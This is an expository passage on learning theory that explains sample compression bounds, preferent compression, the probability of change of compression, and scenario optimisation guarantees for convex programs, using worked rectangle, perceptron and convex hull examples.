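If κ also passes ρ an element q of a finite set Q, then a set of positions no longer determines a single output. It determines |Q| of them, one for each q. The proof applies to each separately, so the bound becomes

|Q| · Σ C(N, i)(1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, 1, …, d.

A string of b bits multiplies the bound by 2^b, or by just under 2^(b+1) if shorter strings are also allowed. This adds b ln 2 to the numerator in the formula for the risk. For the rectangle problem, each bit would raise the risk bound by about 0.0007, while a fifth kept point would multiply the number of position sets by 199, equivalent to adding between seven and eight bits.

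Using more bits than necessary therefore loosens the bound only slightly. For a union of two rectangles, with N = 1000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.052 if κ uses six bits to group the eight kept points, and 0.059 if it uses sixteen bits to encode a full permutation of them. Naslund (2017), in *Compression and VC-Dimension*, counts samples and bits together as a single size k and gives (8/ε)(k log(2/ε) + log(1/δ)) as a sufficient sample size.

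When d = 0, κ keeps no samples and the whole output has to fit into the bits. The bound is then 2^b(1 − ε)^N, which gives

risk ≤ [b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / N.

This is the Occam bound, named after the principle of preferring simple explanations. If an output fits all the data and has a short description in a code fixed in advance, its risk is probably low. Littlestone and Warmuth credit this case to Blumer and colleagues' 1987 paper *Occam's Razor*.

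One can also read the connection in the other direction, by treating the kept samples as a description of the output. Storing the four sides of the rectangle as 32-bit numbers takes 128 bits, which gives an Occam bound of 0.089 for N = 1000. Someone who already has the list of sampled points can instead specify the rectangle by naming four positions in the list, which takes about 35 bits whatever the precision of the coordinates. The compression bound depends on these 35 bits and on the loss of four test points.

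For intervals [0, c], where c has b binary digits, which kind of description is better depends on b. With ε = δ = 0.01, a learner that keeps one sampled point needs about 1,160 samples for any b. A learner that writes out the digits of c needs slightly fewer when b = 10, but about 2,670 when b = 32.

The count C(N, d) is correct as long as κ keeps the samples in their original order. If κ may rearrange or repeat them, there are N^d possible sequences, and Graepel and colleagues give a separate bound for this case. Their main example is the perceptron, which adjusts its hyperplane after each mistake and may go through the data many times, so the same point can cause several mistakes. Rerunning it on the sequence of mistakes alone gives the same hyperplane. By a classical theorem, a perceptron whose hyperplanes pass through the origin makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, where R is the largest distance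 of any data point from the origin and γ is the widest margin by which such a hyperplane can separate the data. If R/γ = 3, there are at most nine mistakes, and for N = 1000 and δ = 0.01 the bound of Graepel and colleagues on the risk is 0.147, regardless of the number of dimensions.

### Outputs that fail on some samples

With real data, there is often no output consistent with every sample, and sometimes the user prefers an inconsistent one. For example, a rectangle that leaves out the ten most remote of 1000 points may be much smaller than one that contains all 1000. Four of the remaining 990 points still determine the smaller rectangle, so d = 4, but it fails on the ten points left out.

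Littlestone and Warmuth reduce this case to the consistent one by keeping the l failures as well, with side information to mark the original d samples. The bound becomes

C(d + l, d) · C(N, d + l) · (1 − ε)^(N−d−l).

For the trimmed rectangle, with l = 10 and δ = 0.01, this limits the risk to 0.081. But the number of sets grows quickly with l, so with 200 points left out, the bound is 0.48.

The other method keeps the d samples and changes the test. Fix T as before, and let r_T be the fraction of the N − d samples outside T on which h_T fails. These samples are independent of h_T, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. This standard result limits how far an observed frequency can stray from the true probability, and here it gives

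Pr[risk of h_T > r_T + t] ≤ e^(−2(N−d)t²).

Adding up over all C(N, d) sets and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

risk ≤ r + √( [ln C(N, d) + ln(1/δ)] / (2(N − d)) ),

where r is the failure rate of the actual output on the samples that κ discarded. Graepel and colleagues prove a version that also lets the user read d off the data, which adds 2 ln N to the numerator under the root.

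With ten points left out, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 0.010 + 0.121 = 0.131, which is worse than the 0.081 from treating the failures as kept samples. With 200 left out, it gives 0.201 + 0.121 = 0.322, which is much better than the 0.48 from treating them as kept samples. Hoeffding's inequality is therefore the better choice only when there are many failures.

The square root makes this guarantee improve more slowly with the number of samples. Halving the gap between the observed failure rate and the bound takes more than four times as many samples, while halving the bound in the consistent case takes a little more than twice as many. This is because a single failure refutes the claim that an output never fails, whereas the observed failure rate of an output that fails 20% of the time fluctuates by an amount of order 1/√N, which makes it hard to distinguish from a slightly worse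 output.

*On statistical learning via the lens of compression* (David, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2016) joins the two rates in one theorem. If r now stands for the failure rate on all N samples, and κ keeps at most half of them, then with probability at least 1 − δ the risk differs from r by less than √(ηr) + η, where

η = 50[d log(N/d) + log(1/δ)] / N.

When r = 0, only η remains in the bound, which recovers the fast rate. The constant 50 makes η greater than 1 for the rectangle with N = 1000, so the theorem is useless there, but it still shows how the error depends on r. The theorem requires only that ρ can rebuild the output. David and colleagues call such a pair (κ, ρ) a *selection scheme*, and conclude that selection schemes of small size do not overfit. The theorem also covers the algorithm that always returns the same unit square. If that square has high risk, its failure rate on the data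 will also be high, which the user will see.

### Is the logarithm necessary?

Up to constants, the bound for consistent outputs is d ln(N/d)/N plus a term for δ. For a class of VC dimension d, the best learning algorithms achieve d/N, without the logarithm. The logarithm in the compression bound may seem to come from a crude proof, because the proof adds up the probabilities of 41 billion heavily overlapping events.

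The log(1/ε) factor is necessary for compression schemes in general. Floyd and Warmuth show that some classes have a learning algorithm with a scheme of size d that needs on the order of (1/ε)(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) samples, which matches their upper bound up to a constant.

For example, suppose P is uniform on M points around a circle. Let ρ return every point except the kept point's clockwise neighbour, or all M points if nothing was kept. Let κ keep a sampled point whose clockwise neighbour is not in the sample, or nothing if the sample contains all M points. The output always fits the data, because any point it excludes is not in the sample. The scheme has size 1, and its risk is 1/M whenever the sample misses at least one point.

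With M = 109 and N = 1000, the sample misses at least one point with probability just over 1%. So for δ = 0.01, no risk bound that holds for every scheme of size 1 can be below 1/109, or about 0.0092. The theorem's bound is 0.0115, which leaves little room for improvement. In general, a sample of size N is likely to miss some point once M ln M exceeds N. M can therefore be about N/ln N, which makes the risk about (ln N)/N. Using d separate circles and keeping one point from each gives a risk of about d ln(N/d)/N.

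In this example κ selects samples that mark a gap in the data. The smallest rectangle is not chosen this way, and the strip argument bounds its risk without a factor of ln N. A suitable stability condition removes this factor for whole families of algorithms.

The logarithm also remains in the agnostic setting, where there may be no output that fits all the data. The measure there is the excess risk, the risk of the output minus the lowest risk that ρ could have achieved with any d or fewer of the samples. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2018), in *A New Lower Bound for Agnostic Learning with Sample Compression Schemes*, show that for the worst ρ and P, even the best κ has an expected excess risk of order √(d log(N/d)/N). The corresponding rate for classes of VC dimension d is √(d/N).

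Hanneke and Kontorovich's construction uses the information in which samples are kept. They divide the points into d blocks and number the points in each block, and ρ converts the binary digits of a kept point's number into a pattern of labels that repeats throughout its block. One kept point then specifies about log₂(N/d) labels, so d kept points can express as much as a class of VC dimension d log₂(N/d). The true labels are coin flips with a slight bias, and N of them are too few to identify the biases reliably. The sample nevertheless tends to contain points whose digits nearly match the best pattern, so ρ could have produced a better output from those points than from the ones κ selects. They also show that log(N/d) rises to log N if ρ may use the order of the kept samples and κ may set that order.

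## Sharper bounds when unused samples do not affect the output

In the circle example, whether a point marks a gap depends on the rest of the sample, including the points that κ discards. For the smallest rectangle, however, κ keeps the same four points even if we delete any of the 996 it discards. This property removes the logarithm from the bound on the risk and, for N = 1000 and δ = 0.01, roughly halves the general bound of 0.029.

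### Stable algorithms and preferent compression

An algorithm A is *stable* if adding a sample that the current output already fits leaves the output unchanged:

if A(S) fits z, then A(S ∪ {z}) = A(S).

Recall that κ is *preferent* if deleting discarded samples never changes its selection:

if κ(S) ⊆ V ⊆ S, then κ(V) = κ(S).

Campi and Garatti start from the equivalent condition that if κ does not select a given subset of the current samples, it cannot select that subset after one more sample is added. They chose the word "preference" because "stability", the usual name in learning theory, might suggest that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output.

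The smallest rectangle meets both conditions. A new point inside the rectangle doesn't move any side, so the algorithm is stable. If V contains the four kept points and lies within S, those four are still the extreme points of V, so κ selects them again. If several points tie for leftmost, κ can keep the lowest of them, and it will still choose that point after other points are removed.

Stability implies preference whenever A is consistent and has a compression map of size d. We rank all small samples in a fixed order, shorter ones first, and let κ(S) be the highest-ranked T ⊆ S for which A(T) = A(S). Suppose T = κ(S) and T ⊆ V ⊆ S. The output A(T) = A(S) fits every sample in V, so by stability we can add the rest of V to T, one sample at a time, without changing the output. Hence A(V) = A(S). Any subset of V that gives this output is also a subset of S, and T ranks first among the subsets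 of S that give it, so κ(V) = T.

Neither property implies the other without further assumptions. For example, when each constraint excludes one natural number, the algorithm that returns the smallest unexcluded number is stable but has no preferent scheme of any finite size. Another algorithm returns one more than the largest excluded number. If the samples exclude 4, 0, 1, 7, 1 and 2, it returns 8, and κ needs to keep only the sample that excludes 7. This κ is preferent, because deleting the other samples leaves 7 the largest. But the algorithm isn't stable, because a new sample that excludes 9 is compatible with the decision 8 but changes it to 10. Bousquet and colleagues use the same technique to build a preferent scheme of size 1 for the class of single-point concepts.

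The circle scheme is not preferent. The compression map κ keeps nothing from a sample that contains all M points, so preference would require it to keep nothing from any smaller sample either.

### Removing the logarithm

For the *expected* risk, preference gives a bound without a logarithm. Suppose 1001 points are drawn. If κ would discard the last one, deleting it does not change the rectangle, so the rectangle around the first 1000 points contains it. The last point can therefore fall outside that rectangle only if it is one of the four that κ keeps. Every point is equally likely to come last, so the expected risk is at most 4/1001, or about 0.004. For a preferent scheme of size d with consistent outputs, the same argument gives a bound of d/(N + 1).

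Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published this argument for support vector machines in 1974, and by Chervonenkis's account they had proved the result in 1966. But a small expected risk only weakly limits how often an unlucky sample leads to a high risk. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its mean, and here it shows only that the rectangle's risk exceeds 0.4 with probability at most 0.01.

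Bousquet and colleagues proved the missing high-probability bound. Before looking at the data, we divide the 1000 positions in the sample into eight blocks of 125. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to choose four of these blocks. For each choice, we compute the smallest rectangle around the 500 points in the chosen blocks and test it on the other 500. A rectangle with risk above ε passes its test with probability at most (1 − ε)^500.

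The four points that determine the full rectangle lie in at most four blocks, so at least one of the 70 choices includes them all. By the preference property, κ selects the same four points from those 500, so the resulting rectangle is the one around all 1000 points, and it passes its test. The full rectangle can therefore have risk above ε only if at least one of the 70 rectangles has risk above ε and still passes its test, which has probability at most 70(1 − ε)^500. Setting this bound equal to 0.01 gives ε = 0.0176.

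For a preferent scheme of size d, the proof uses 2d blocks. There are fewer than 4^d ways to choose d of them, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

risk ≤ [2/(N − 2d)] · [d ln 4 + ln(1/δ)],

provided that N > 2d and the output is consistent. The general bound pays about ln(N/d) for each kept sample, while this one pays a constant. For the rectangle, the rounded formula gives 0.0205.

The number of blocks can be chosen freely. With 1000 blocks of one point each, the argument becomes the proof for general schemes, with 41 billion choices, 996 test points and a bound of 0.0287. With fifteen blocks, there are 1,365 choices and at least 732 test points, which gives a bound of 0.0160. Larger blocks reduce the number of outputs to cover but leave fewer test points. This trade-off is possible only because the other points in the blocks do not affect the output of κ.

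For the support vector machine in n dimensions, which has a preferent scheme of size n + 1, the theorem shows that a sample size of order

n/ε + (1/ε) ln(1/δ)

suffices on separable data. No learning algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Whether the support vector machine achieves it had been an open question since 1974.

### Sizes read from the data

Hanneke and Kontorovich weaken the definition so that deleting discarded samples has to preserve only the output, and not the selection itself. They also drop the fixed limit on size. If κ keeps k < N/2 samples on the data at hand and the output is consistent, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

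risk ≤ [2/(N − 2k)] · [k ln 4 + ln((k + 1)(k + 2)/δ)].

The proof gives size k a share δ/((k + 1)(k + 2)) of the failure probability, and these shares add up to δ. A user who learned from the data, rather than in advance, that four points were enough to fix the rectangle would get a bound of 0.027, compared with 0.036 without preference.

This result helps with the perceptron. Deleting an example that never caused a mistake leaves its run unchanged, so κ can keep just the examples that caused mistakes, each once and in its original place. With at most nine mistakes, N = 1000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.044, while the general bound for a size read from the data is 0.060. More generally, if r is the largest distance of a data point from the origin and γ is the margin, Hanneke and Kontorovich show that both the perceptron and the support vector machine have risk of order

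(r²/γ² + ln(1/δ))/N

in any number of dimensions. Previous bounds for the support vector machine had an extra logarithmic factor.

For outputs that fail on some of the data, Hanneke and Kontorovich prove that the risk of a stable scheme of size d differs from the observed failure rate by at most

√( [4/(N − 2d)] · [d ln 4 + ln(4/δ)] ).

This bound also has no ln N, but its constants are large. For d = 4, N = 1000 and δ = 0.01, it allows a gap of 0.216, whereas the bound for general schemes allows 0.121. The new bound becomes tighter only at around seven billion samples, so it is mainly of theoretical interest. It shows that the lower bound for general schemes does not apply to stable ones.

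### The probability of change of compression

Campi and Garatti set the reconstruction function aside at first and study κ alone. Their central quantity is the *probability of change of compression*,

φ(S) = Pr[κ(κ(S) ∪ {z}) ≠ κ(S)],

where S is fixed and z is a fresh sample. Note that z joins the kept samples and not the full sample.

If A is consistent and (κ, ρ) is a preferent scheme for it, the risk of A(S) is at most φ(S). To see why, suppose that adding z does not change the selection. Then

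A(κ(S) ∪ {z}) = ρ(κ(κ(S) ∪ {z})) = ρ(κ(S)) = A(S).

The output on the left fits z because A is consistent, so A(S) fits z too. The compression therefore changes whenever A(S) fails to fit z. For the rectangle the converse also holds, apart from ties, and φ equals the risk. For the algorithm that returns one more than the largest excluded number, φ can be much larger than the risk. If it has returned 8, any sample that excludes 8 or a larger number changes the selection, but only a sample that excludes 8 itself violates the decision.

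When the output can fail on some samples, let κ̃ keep any such samples along with everything κ keeps. The *observed complexity* k is the number of samples κ̃ keeps. If V lies between κ̃(S) and S, then κ selects the same samples from V as from S, so the output is the same, and V contains every sample on which it fails. Hence κ̃ is also preferent. Rerunning A on κ̃(S) gives A(S), so no side information is needed to separate the failures from the rest.

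The theorem holds for any preferent κ, with no limit on how many samples it keeps. Let k be the number kept on the data at hand. With probability at least 1 − δ,

φ(S) ≤ ε(k, N, δ),

where for k < N the value ε = ε(k, N, δ) is the only solution between 0 and 1 of

C(N, k)(1 − ε)^(N−k) = (δ/N) · Σ C(m, k)(1 − ε)^(m−k), summed over m = k, …, N − 1,

and ε(N, N, δ) = 1. The equation is easier to read after multiplying both sides by Nε^(k+1). If B is the number of failures in N independent trials that each fail with probability ε, it becomes

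Nε · Pr[B = k] = δ · Pr[B > k].

For k = 4, N = 1000 and δ = 0.01, the solution is ε = 0.0149. At this ε, the mean of B is 14.9 and the probability of exactly four failures is about 0.00067. The bound is lower than the 0.024 from the strip argument, even though the latter uses the geometry of rectangles. When k stays fixed, ε(k, N, δ) shrinks in proportion to 1/N. With δ = 0.01, this bound requires about 1,490 points to bring the rectangle's risk below 0.01, compared with 2,397 for the strip argument and 3,380 for the general compression bound.

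The gain is also large when the output fails on part of the data. The earlier rectangle leaves out the ten of 1000 points that are farthest from a fixed centre. A κ that kept only the four points on the sides would not be preferent, since deleting one of the ten would cause the algorithm to leave out another point instead. If κ keeps the ten as well, it is preferent, k = 14, and the bound falls from 0.081 to 0.031. With 200 points left out, k = 204 and the bound falls from 0.322 to 0.253. At k = 204, the consistent-case bound of Hanneke and Kontorovich is above 1, because it multiplies k/N by a constant greater than 1.

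These bounds also support the "wait-and-judge" guarantees of scenario optimisation and Pick-to-Learn, a procedure that turns an arbitrary learner into a preferent compression.

### A proof by counting

The original proof from 2023 solves an optimisation problem over a space of measures. Paccagnan and Tirlea replace it with a short counting argument. Assume for now that no two samples coincide. Write S_m for the first m samples, write ε_k for ε(k, N, δ), and define

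p(k, m) = Pr[κ(S_m) = S_k and φ(S_m) > ε_k] for 0 ≤ k ≤ m ≤ N.

This is the probability both that κ, applied to the first m samples, keeps exactly the first k and that the bound fails. These probabilities form a triangular array with a row for each m and a column for each k.

We want to bound the probability that the bound fails on all N samples. κ might keep any of the C(N, k) subsets of size k, and by symmetry each is as likely as S_k to be the kept set when the bound fails. The failure probability is therefore

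Σ C(N, k) p(k, N), summed over k = 0, …, N − 1.

The case k = N contributes nothing because the bound is then 1. Two inequalities control the array.

Along a row, Σ C(m, k) p(k, m) ≤ 1, where the sum runs over k = 0, …, m. By the same symmetry, this sum is the probability that φ(S_m) exceeds the value of ε for the number of samples that κ keeps from S_m.

Down a column, p(k, m + 1) ≤ (1 − ε_k) p(k, m). Suppose κ keeps S_k from the first m + 1 samples. By the preference property, it also keeps S_k from the first m samples, and from S_k together with the new sample. So the new sample did not change the compression. When φ(S_m) > ε_k, this happens with probability below 1 − ε_k.

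The column inequality lets us pass from N samples to any smaller number m:

p(k, N) ≤ (1 − ε_k)^(N−m) p(k, m).

Going all the way down to m = k and using p(k, k) ≤ 1 gives C(N, k)(1 − ε_k)^(N−k), the term in the bound for general schemes. Stopping earlier is better because the C(m, k) subsets in row m compete for a total probability of at most 1. The best place to stop depends on k, so Paccagnan and Tirlea average over all the rows. For each k they choose non-negative weights α(k, m) that add up to 1 over m = k, …, N − 1, and obtain

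p(k, N) ≤ Σ α(k, m)(1 − ε_k)^(N−m) p(k, m).

They set the weights so that

C(N, k)(1 − ε_k)^(N−m) α(k, m) = (δ/N) C(m, k).

After this substitution, the failure probability is at most

(δ/N) · Σ_m Σ_k C(m, k) p(k, m).

The inner sum is at most 1 by the row inequality, and there are N rows, so the total is at most δ. We still need the weights for each k to add up to 1. That condition is the equation that defines ε(k, N, δ), which explains the equation's odd form.

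If samples can coincide, we can attach an independent random number between 0 and 1 to each one and have κ break ties between identical samples by selecting those with the lowest numbers first. This makes the samples distinct and keeps κ preferent.

### A compression that reaches the bound

Paccagnan and Tirlea also show that the failure probability δ in this theorem is not an overestimate, using an example whose samples are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. For a small η > 0, they set thresholds t_k = ε(k, N, δ) + η. κ sorts the sample from smallest to largest and compares the smallest number with t_0, the next with t_1, and so on. It keeps each number that does not exceed its threshold, and stops at the first that does or when it has kept all N.

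This κ is preferent. Deleting discarded numbers leaves the kept ones at the front of the list, and the next number, if there is one, is at least as large as the one that failed before, so it fails too. Suppose κ keeps k < N numbers. The thresholds increase with k, so a fresh number changes the selection exactly when it is at most t_k. The probability of change of compression is therefore ε(k, N, δ) + η (or 1, if that is smaller), which slightly exceeds the bound, so the bound fails whenever κ keeps fewer than N numbers.

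For N = 2 and δ = 0.05 we can check the probabilities by hand. The equation gives ε(0) = 0.829 and ε(1) = 0.9875. Ignoring η, κ keeps both numbers if the smaller is at most 0.829 and the larger at most 0.9875. The probability that both are below 0.9875, minus the probability that both lie between the two thresholds, is

0.9875² − (0.9875 − 0.829)² = 0.95.

In the remaining 5% of cases κ keeps fewer than two numbers and the bound fails. For general N, the row and column inequalities both become equalities as η tends to zero, so the failure probability tends to δ. The small η is necessary because at η = 0 the probability of change only equals the bound, so the bound never fails.

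The construction also shows that lowering the curve ε(k, N, δ) at even a single k < N, with the rest unchanged, would break the guarantee, because κ would be more likely to stop early and the failure probability would rise above δ. This worst case has little in common with the rectangle. With probability close to 1 − δ, κ keeps the entire sample, where the bound is trivially 1. An algorithm that never keeps more than four points cannot behave this way, so this kind of tightness does not show that 0.0149 is the best possible bound for the rectangle.

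### k/N and a margin of order 1/√N

When k grows in proportion to N, the 2023 curve approaches k/N, but with a margin of order √(ln N/N). For an event fixed in advance, the observed frequency needs a margin of only 1/√N. Garatti and Campi remove the remaining logarithm. For any preferent scheme, with probability at least 1 − δ,

risk ≤ k/N + max{1, 2 ln(1/δ)}/√N,

whatever the value of k. Using the data to choose the output therefore doesn't slow the rate at which one can estimate its risk, as long as k, and not just the number of failures, goes into the estimate.

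The term k/N cannot be smaller, as an example with N = 1000 uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 shows. The algorithm returns an interval from some starting point up to 1. If at least 100 samples fall below 0.1, κ keeps all of them and the interval starts at 0.1. Otherwise κ keeps the 100 smallest samples and the interval starts at the largest of them. The interval never extends below 0.1, so its risk is at least 0.1. With probability at least one half, no more than 100 samples fall below 0.1, and then k is exactly 100. For any δ below one half, a valid bound must therefore be at least 0.1 at k = 100. The same construction works for every other k.

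### Convex hulls

The convex hull of N points is the smallest convex region that contains them all. Its empirical error is therefore always zero, so the observed failure rate can be a poor guide. κ keeps the corners of the hull, which is a preferent choice, and k is the number of corners.

By the argument that gave 4/1001 for the rectangle, the expected risk of the hull around N points is the expected number of corners for N + 1 points, divided by N + 1 (assuming no ties). How fast that number grows depends on the distribution. Garatti and Campi collect several results from geometry:

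| Distribution of the points | Expected number of corners, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Symmetric Gaussian in the plane | √(ln N) |
| Uniform on a disc | N^(1/3) |
| Uniform in a three-dimensional ball | N^(1/2) |
| Uniform in a four-dimensional ball | N^(3/5) |
| Uniform on the circumference of a circle | N |

In the first three cases the risk is of order 1/√N or less, so an empirical error of zero underestimates it by no more than the usual margin. In the four-dimensional ball the risk is of order N^(−2/5), which shrinks more slowly than 1/√N, so adding a margin of order 1/√N to the empirical error cannot give a valid bound. On the circumference every point is a corner, so k/N is 1. A new point almost surely falls outside the hull, so the risk is also 1 for every N, while the empirical error stays at zero.

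Garatti and Campi use a lower bound from the 2023 theory to show that the risk in four dimensions is this high for nearly every sample, not just on average. Campi and Garatti prove that φ(S) is also at least k/N minus a small margin under two further conditions. The first is that no single sample value has positive probability, which holds for any distribution with a density. The second is that samples that would each leave the selection unchanged also leave it unchanged when they arrive together, which holds for convex hulls. For hulls the risk equals φ(S), so under these conditions it is close to k/N from both sides. In simulations with 1000 points in three dimensions, Gaussian points and points from a cube gave very different numbers of corners and very different risks, but both sets of results stayed between the two bounds and filled much of the space between them.

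The condition on single values is necessary. Suppose every sample is the same point, and κ keeps up to 100 copies of it. With N = 100, κ keeps the whole sample and k/N = 1, but adding a 101st copy does not change the selection, so φ(S) = 0.

### How a tight bound can still be improved

Paccagnan and Tirlea write that preference alone cannot improve on the 2023 bound, yet a month later Garatti and Campi obtain a better margin from preference alone. The two theorems are compatible because tightness allows a curve to be lower than the 2023 curve for some k, provided it is higher for others.

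The counting proof makes room for such curves. It gives each row m the same share δ/N of the failure probability, but it works for any shares δ_0, …, δ_(N−1) that add up to δ. The shares determine the curve through

C(N, k)(1 − ε)^(N−k) = Σ δ_m C(m, k)(1 − ε)^(m−k), summed over m = k, …, N − 1.

Garatti and Campi put all of δ on the single sample size M = N − ⌊√N⌋, where ⌊√N⌋ is √N rounded down. The equation then has an explicit solution,

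ε_k = 1 − [δ C(M, k)/C(N, k)]^(1/(N−M)) for k ≤ M,

and ε_k = 1 for k > M. The square root comes from a compromise. If g = N − M, the margin at k = 0 is about ln(1/δ)/g, so a small g is costly there. But every k above N − g gets the trivial bound 1, which can exceed k/N by almost g/N. With g close to √N, both are of order 1/√N.

For N = 1000, this choice gives M = 969. At k = 4 the new curve is then 0.142, nearly ten times the 2023 curve's 0.0149. The simplified formula with k/N and 1/√N gives 0.295. The new curve is lower only once k exceeds about 650. For the rectangle, the 2023 curve's relative advantage grows with N, because it shrinks like 1/N while the new curve shrinks like 1/√N.

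One can also put all of δ on a much smaller sample size. Garatti and Campi show that, for any single k, the lowest bound this method can give comes from placing all of δ on one suitable m. For k = 4 that is m = 298. The following values are for N = 1000 and δ = 0.01:

| Where δ goes | k = 4 | k = 204 | k = 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on m = 298 | 0.0134 | 0.370 | 1 |
| Equal shares on m = 0, …, 999 | 0.0149 | 0.253 | 0.754 |
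| All on m = 969 | 0.142 | 0.317 | 0.751 |

Each row is a valid guarantee, but the user has to choose one before seeing k, because picking the lowest of the three afterwards could raise the failure probability above δ. The first row is the natural choice for the rectangle, since k is at most four. Equal shares give an only slightly looser bound in that case, and they still give a useful one when k might be large.

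## Optimisation with sampled constraints: guarantees set before solving

The smallest rectangle is also the solution of a convex program with four variables. Convexity allows a tighter guarantee than preferent compression, lowering the bound on the rectangle's risk from 0.015 to 0.010. It also lets engineers calculate, before solving a program, how many samples to collect.

### Replacing infinitely many constraints with N

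Suppose a design x, a list of d real numbers, has to satisfy a constraint that depends on an uncertain quantity z, such as a load or a physical parameter. For each value of z, the designs that satisfy the constraint form a closed convex set. The objective to be minimised is a linear function of x. A convex objective s(x) can be put in this form by minimising a new variable h subject to s(x) ≤ h.

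*Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) describes two older ways to handle the uncertainty. Robust optimisation requires the design to satisfy the constraint for every possible value of z. There are usually infinitely many values, and the program is often too hard to solve. Chance-constrained optimisation, which goes back to work by Charnes and Cooper in the 1950s, requires only that the violation probability be at most ε. But the set of designs that meet this requirement may not be convex, even when each constraint is, so this program is usually hard to solve as well.

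The scenario approach draws N values of z at random and finds the design that minimises the objective subject to the N corresponding constraints. This is a convex program, which standard software can solve. *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (2006), also by Calafiore and Campi, applied the idea to a wide class of control problems that are computationally intractable in their robust form. The number of samples the approach needs does not depend on the number of uncertain quantities, whereas the size of a regular grid grows exponentially with that number.

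Accepting a small probability of violation can greatly reduce the objective value. In an example from Calafiore and Campi, z is uniform between 0 and 1, and the program minimises a single design variable x. The constraint is x ≥ 1,000,000 if z is below one in a million, and x ≥ 0 otherwise. The robust solution is 1,000,000. A scenario program with N = 1000 returns 0 unless one of the samples falls in the rare range, which happens with probability about 0.001. Whether 0 is a sensible answer depends on how bad a violation would be, which the violation probability doesn't measure.

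### At most d support constraints

A *support constraint* is a sampled constraint whose removal changes the solution. Calafiore and Campi prove that a convex program with d variables has at most d support constraints, however many constraints it has. Their proof reduces the dimension one step at a time, but Radon's theorem, a standard result in geometry, gives a shorter proof.

Suppose there were d + 1 support constraints. Let x* be the solution, and let x_k be the solution after removing the k-th of these constraints. Each x_k has a lower objective value than x* and satisfies all constraints except the k-th. Choose an objective value slightly below that of x*, and move each x_k in a straight line towards x* until it reaches this value. By convexity, the moved point still satisfies all constraints except possibly the k-th.

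The d + 1 moved points all have the same cost, so they lie in a flat space of dimension d − 1. By Radon's theorem, any d + 1 points in such a space can be split into two groups whose convex hulls have a point y in common. If k belongs to the first group, every point in the second group satisfies constraint k, and so does y, because it lies in their convex hull. The same argument works with the groups swapped. So y satisfies every constraint and has a lower cost than x*, which is impossible.

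This theorem gives a compression map of size d. If N > d, at least one constraint is not a support constraint, and removing it leaves the solution unchanged. The same argument applies to the remaining N − 1 constraints, and so on until only d are left. The smaller programs must also have solutions, and if a program has several optimal solutions, a fixed rule must select one, such as the one closest to the origin. Convex programs are also stable, since adding a constraint that the optimum already satisfies cannot produce a better optimum, so they have a preferent compression of size d.

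### What degeneracy spoils

κ cannot always keep only the support constraints, because they are not always enough to recover the solution. If two points in the running example tie for leftmost, neither is a support constraint, since removing either one leaves the rectangle unchanged, but removing both moves its left side. A program is *non-degenerate* if solving it with only its support constraints gives the same optimum.

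Ties of this kind have probability zero when the distribution has a density, but degeneracy can occur even then. Suppose we minimise y subject to y ≥ sx for N random slopes s. If at least two slopes are positive and at least two are negative, the solution is x = y = 0, and removing any single constraint doesn't change it. The problem therefore has no support constraints, although one constraint with a positive slope and one with a negative slope are enough to fix the solution. All N constraints are *active*, meaning they hold with equality at the solution. As *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) points out, every support constraint of a convex program is active, but the converse is false.

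In *Random Convex Programs*, Calafiore (2010) calls a smallest subset of the constraints that preserves the optimum an *essential set*. For a feasible program it has at most d members, and it is unique exactly when the program is non-degenerate. A degenerate program therefore still has a compression map, but the essential set it selects is not the only one. This matters for proofs that partition the possible samples by which constraints determine the solution.

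Researchers disagree on how restrictive the non-degeneracy assumption is. The 2019 paper considers it mild because it excludes only anomalous cases. *Improved Compression-Based PAC Bounds for General Scenario Decision Making* (Berger, 2025) calls it restrictive because it rules out discrete distributions and nobody can check it when the distribution is unknown. Measurements rounded to a few digits follow a discrete distribution, so Berger's objection applies to much real data.

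### The 2008 bound

The first guarantee from Calafiore and Campi was that the expected risk is at most d/(N + 1), by the same argument that gave 4/1001 for the rectangle. Markov's inequality then shows that N ≥ d/(εδ) − 1 samples suffice. In their numerical example, a linear program with two variables and ε = δ = 0.01, this meant 19,999 samples. The cost came out as −1.5594, compared with −1.5590 for the exact robust solution. Their 2006 work replaced this guarantee with

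Pr[risk > ε] ≤ C(N, d)(1 − ε)^(N−d),

which is the formula that Littlestone and Warmuth had found for compression schemes twenty years earlier.

Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, improved this to

Pr[risk > ε] ≤ Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, 1, …, d − 1.

The right-hand side is the probability of fewer than d successes in N independent trials that each succeed with probability ε. We write B(j; N, ε) for the probability of at most j successes, so the bound is B(d − 1; N, ε). With this bound, the linear program with two variables needs 662 samples instead of 19,999.

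For the rectangle, d = 4 and N = 1000. Setting B(3; 1000, ε) equal to 0.01 gives ε = 0.0100. The earlier bounds were higher because they assumed less:

| What the guarantee uses | Bound on the risk, N = 1000 | Points needed for a risk of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Four points are enough to reconstruct a consistent output | 0.029 | 3,380 |
| The selection of points is also preferent | 0.015 | about 1,490 |
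| The output solves a convex program with four variables | 0.010 | 1,001 |

All three rows have δ = 0.01 and hold for every distribution on the plane.

### Where the exact formula comes from

A program is *fully supported* if, with probability one, it has exactly d support constraints whenever there are at least d samples. For these programs, Campi and Garatti prove that the formula holds with equality.

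Take the solution of the program with only d random constraints, and let F(α) be the probability that its risk is at most α. Now draw m ≥ d constraints. Apart from cases of probability zero, the first d are the support constraints exactly when the solution they determine satisfies the other m − d. If that solution has risk α, this happens with probability (1 − α)^(m−d). Averaging over α gives the probability that the first d are the support constraints. By symmetry, every other set of d constraints has the same probability. Exactly one set is the right one, so

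C(m, d) · ∫ (1 − α)^(m−d) dF(α) = 1 for every m ≥ d.

These equations specify all the moments of 1 − α, which determine its distribution because it takes values in a bounded interval. The only solution is therefore F(α) = α^d, whatever the program and the distribution of its constraints.

The smallest interval containing two points u and v, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, gives an easy check of this. Its risk is 1 − |u − v|, which is at most α with probability α².

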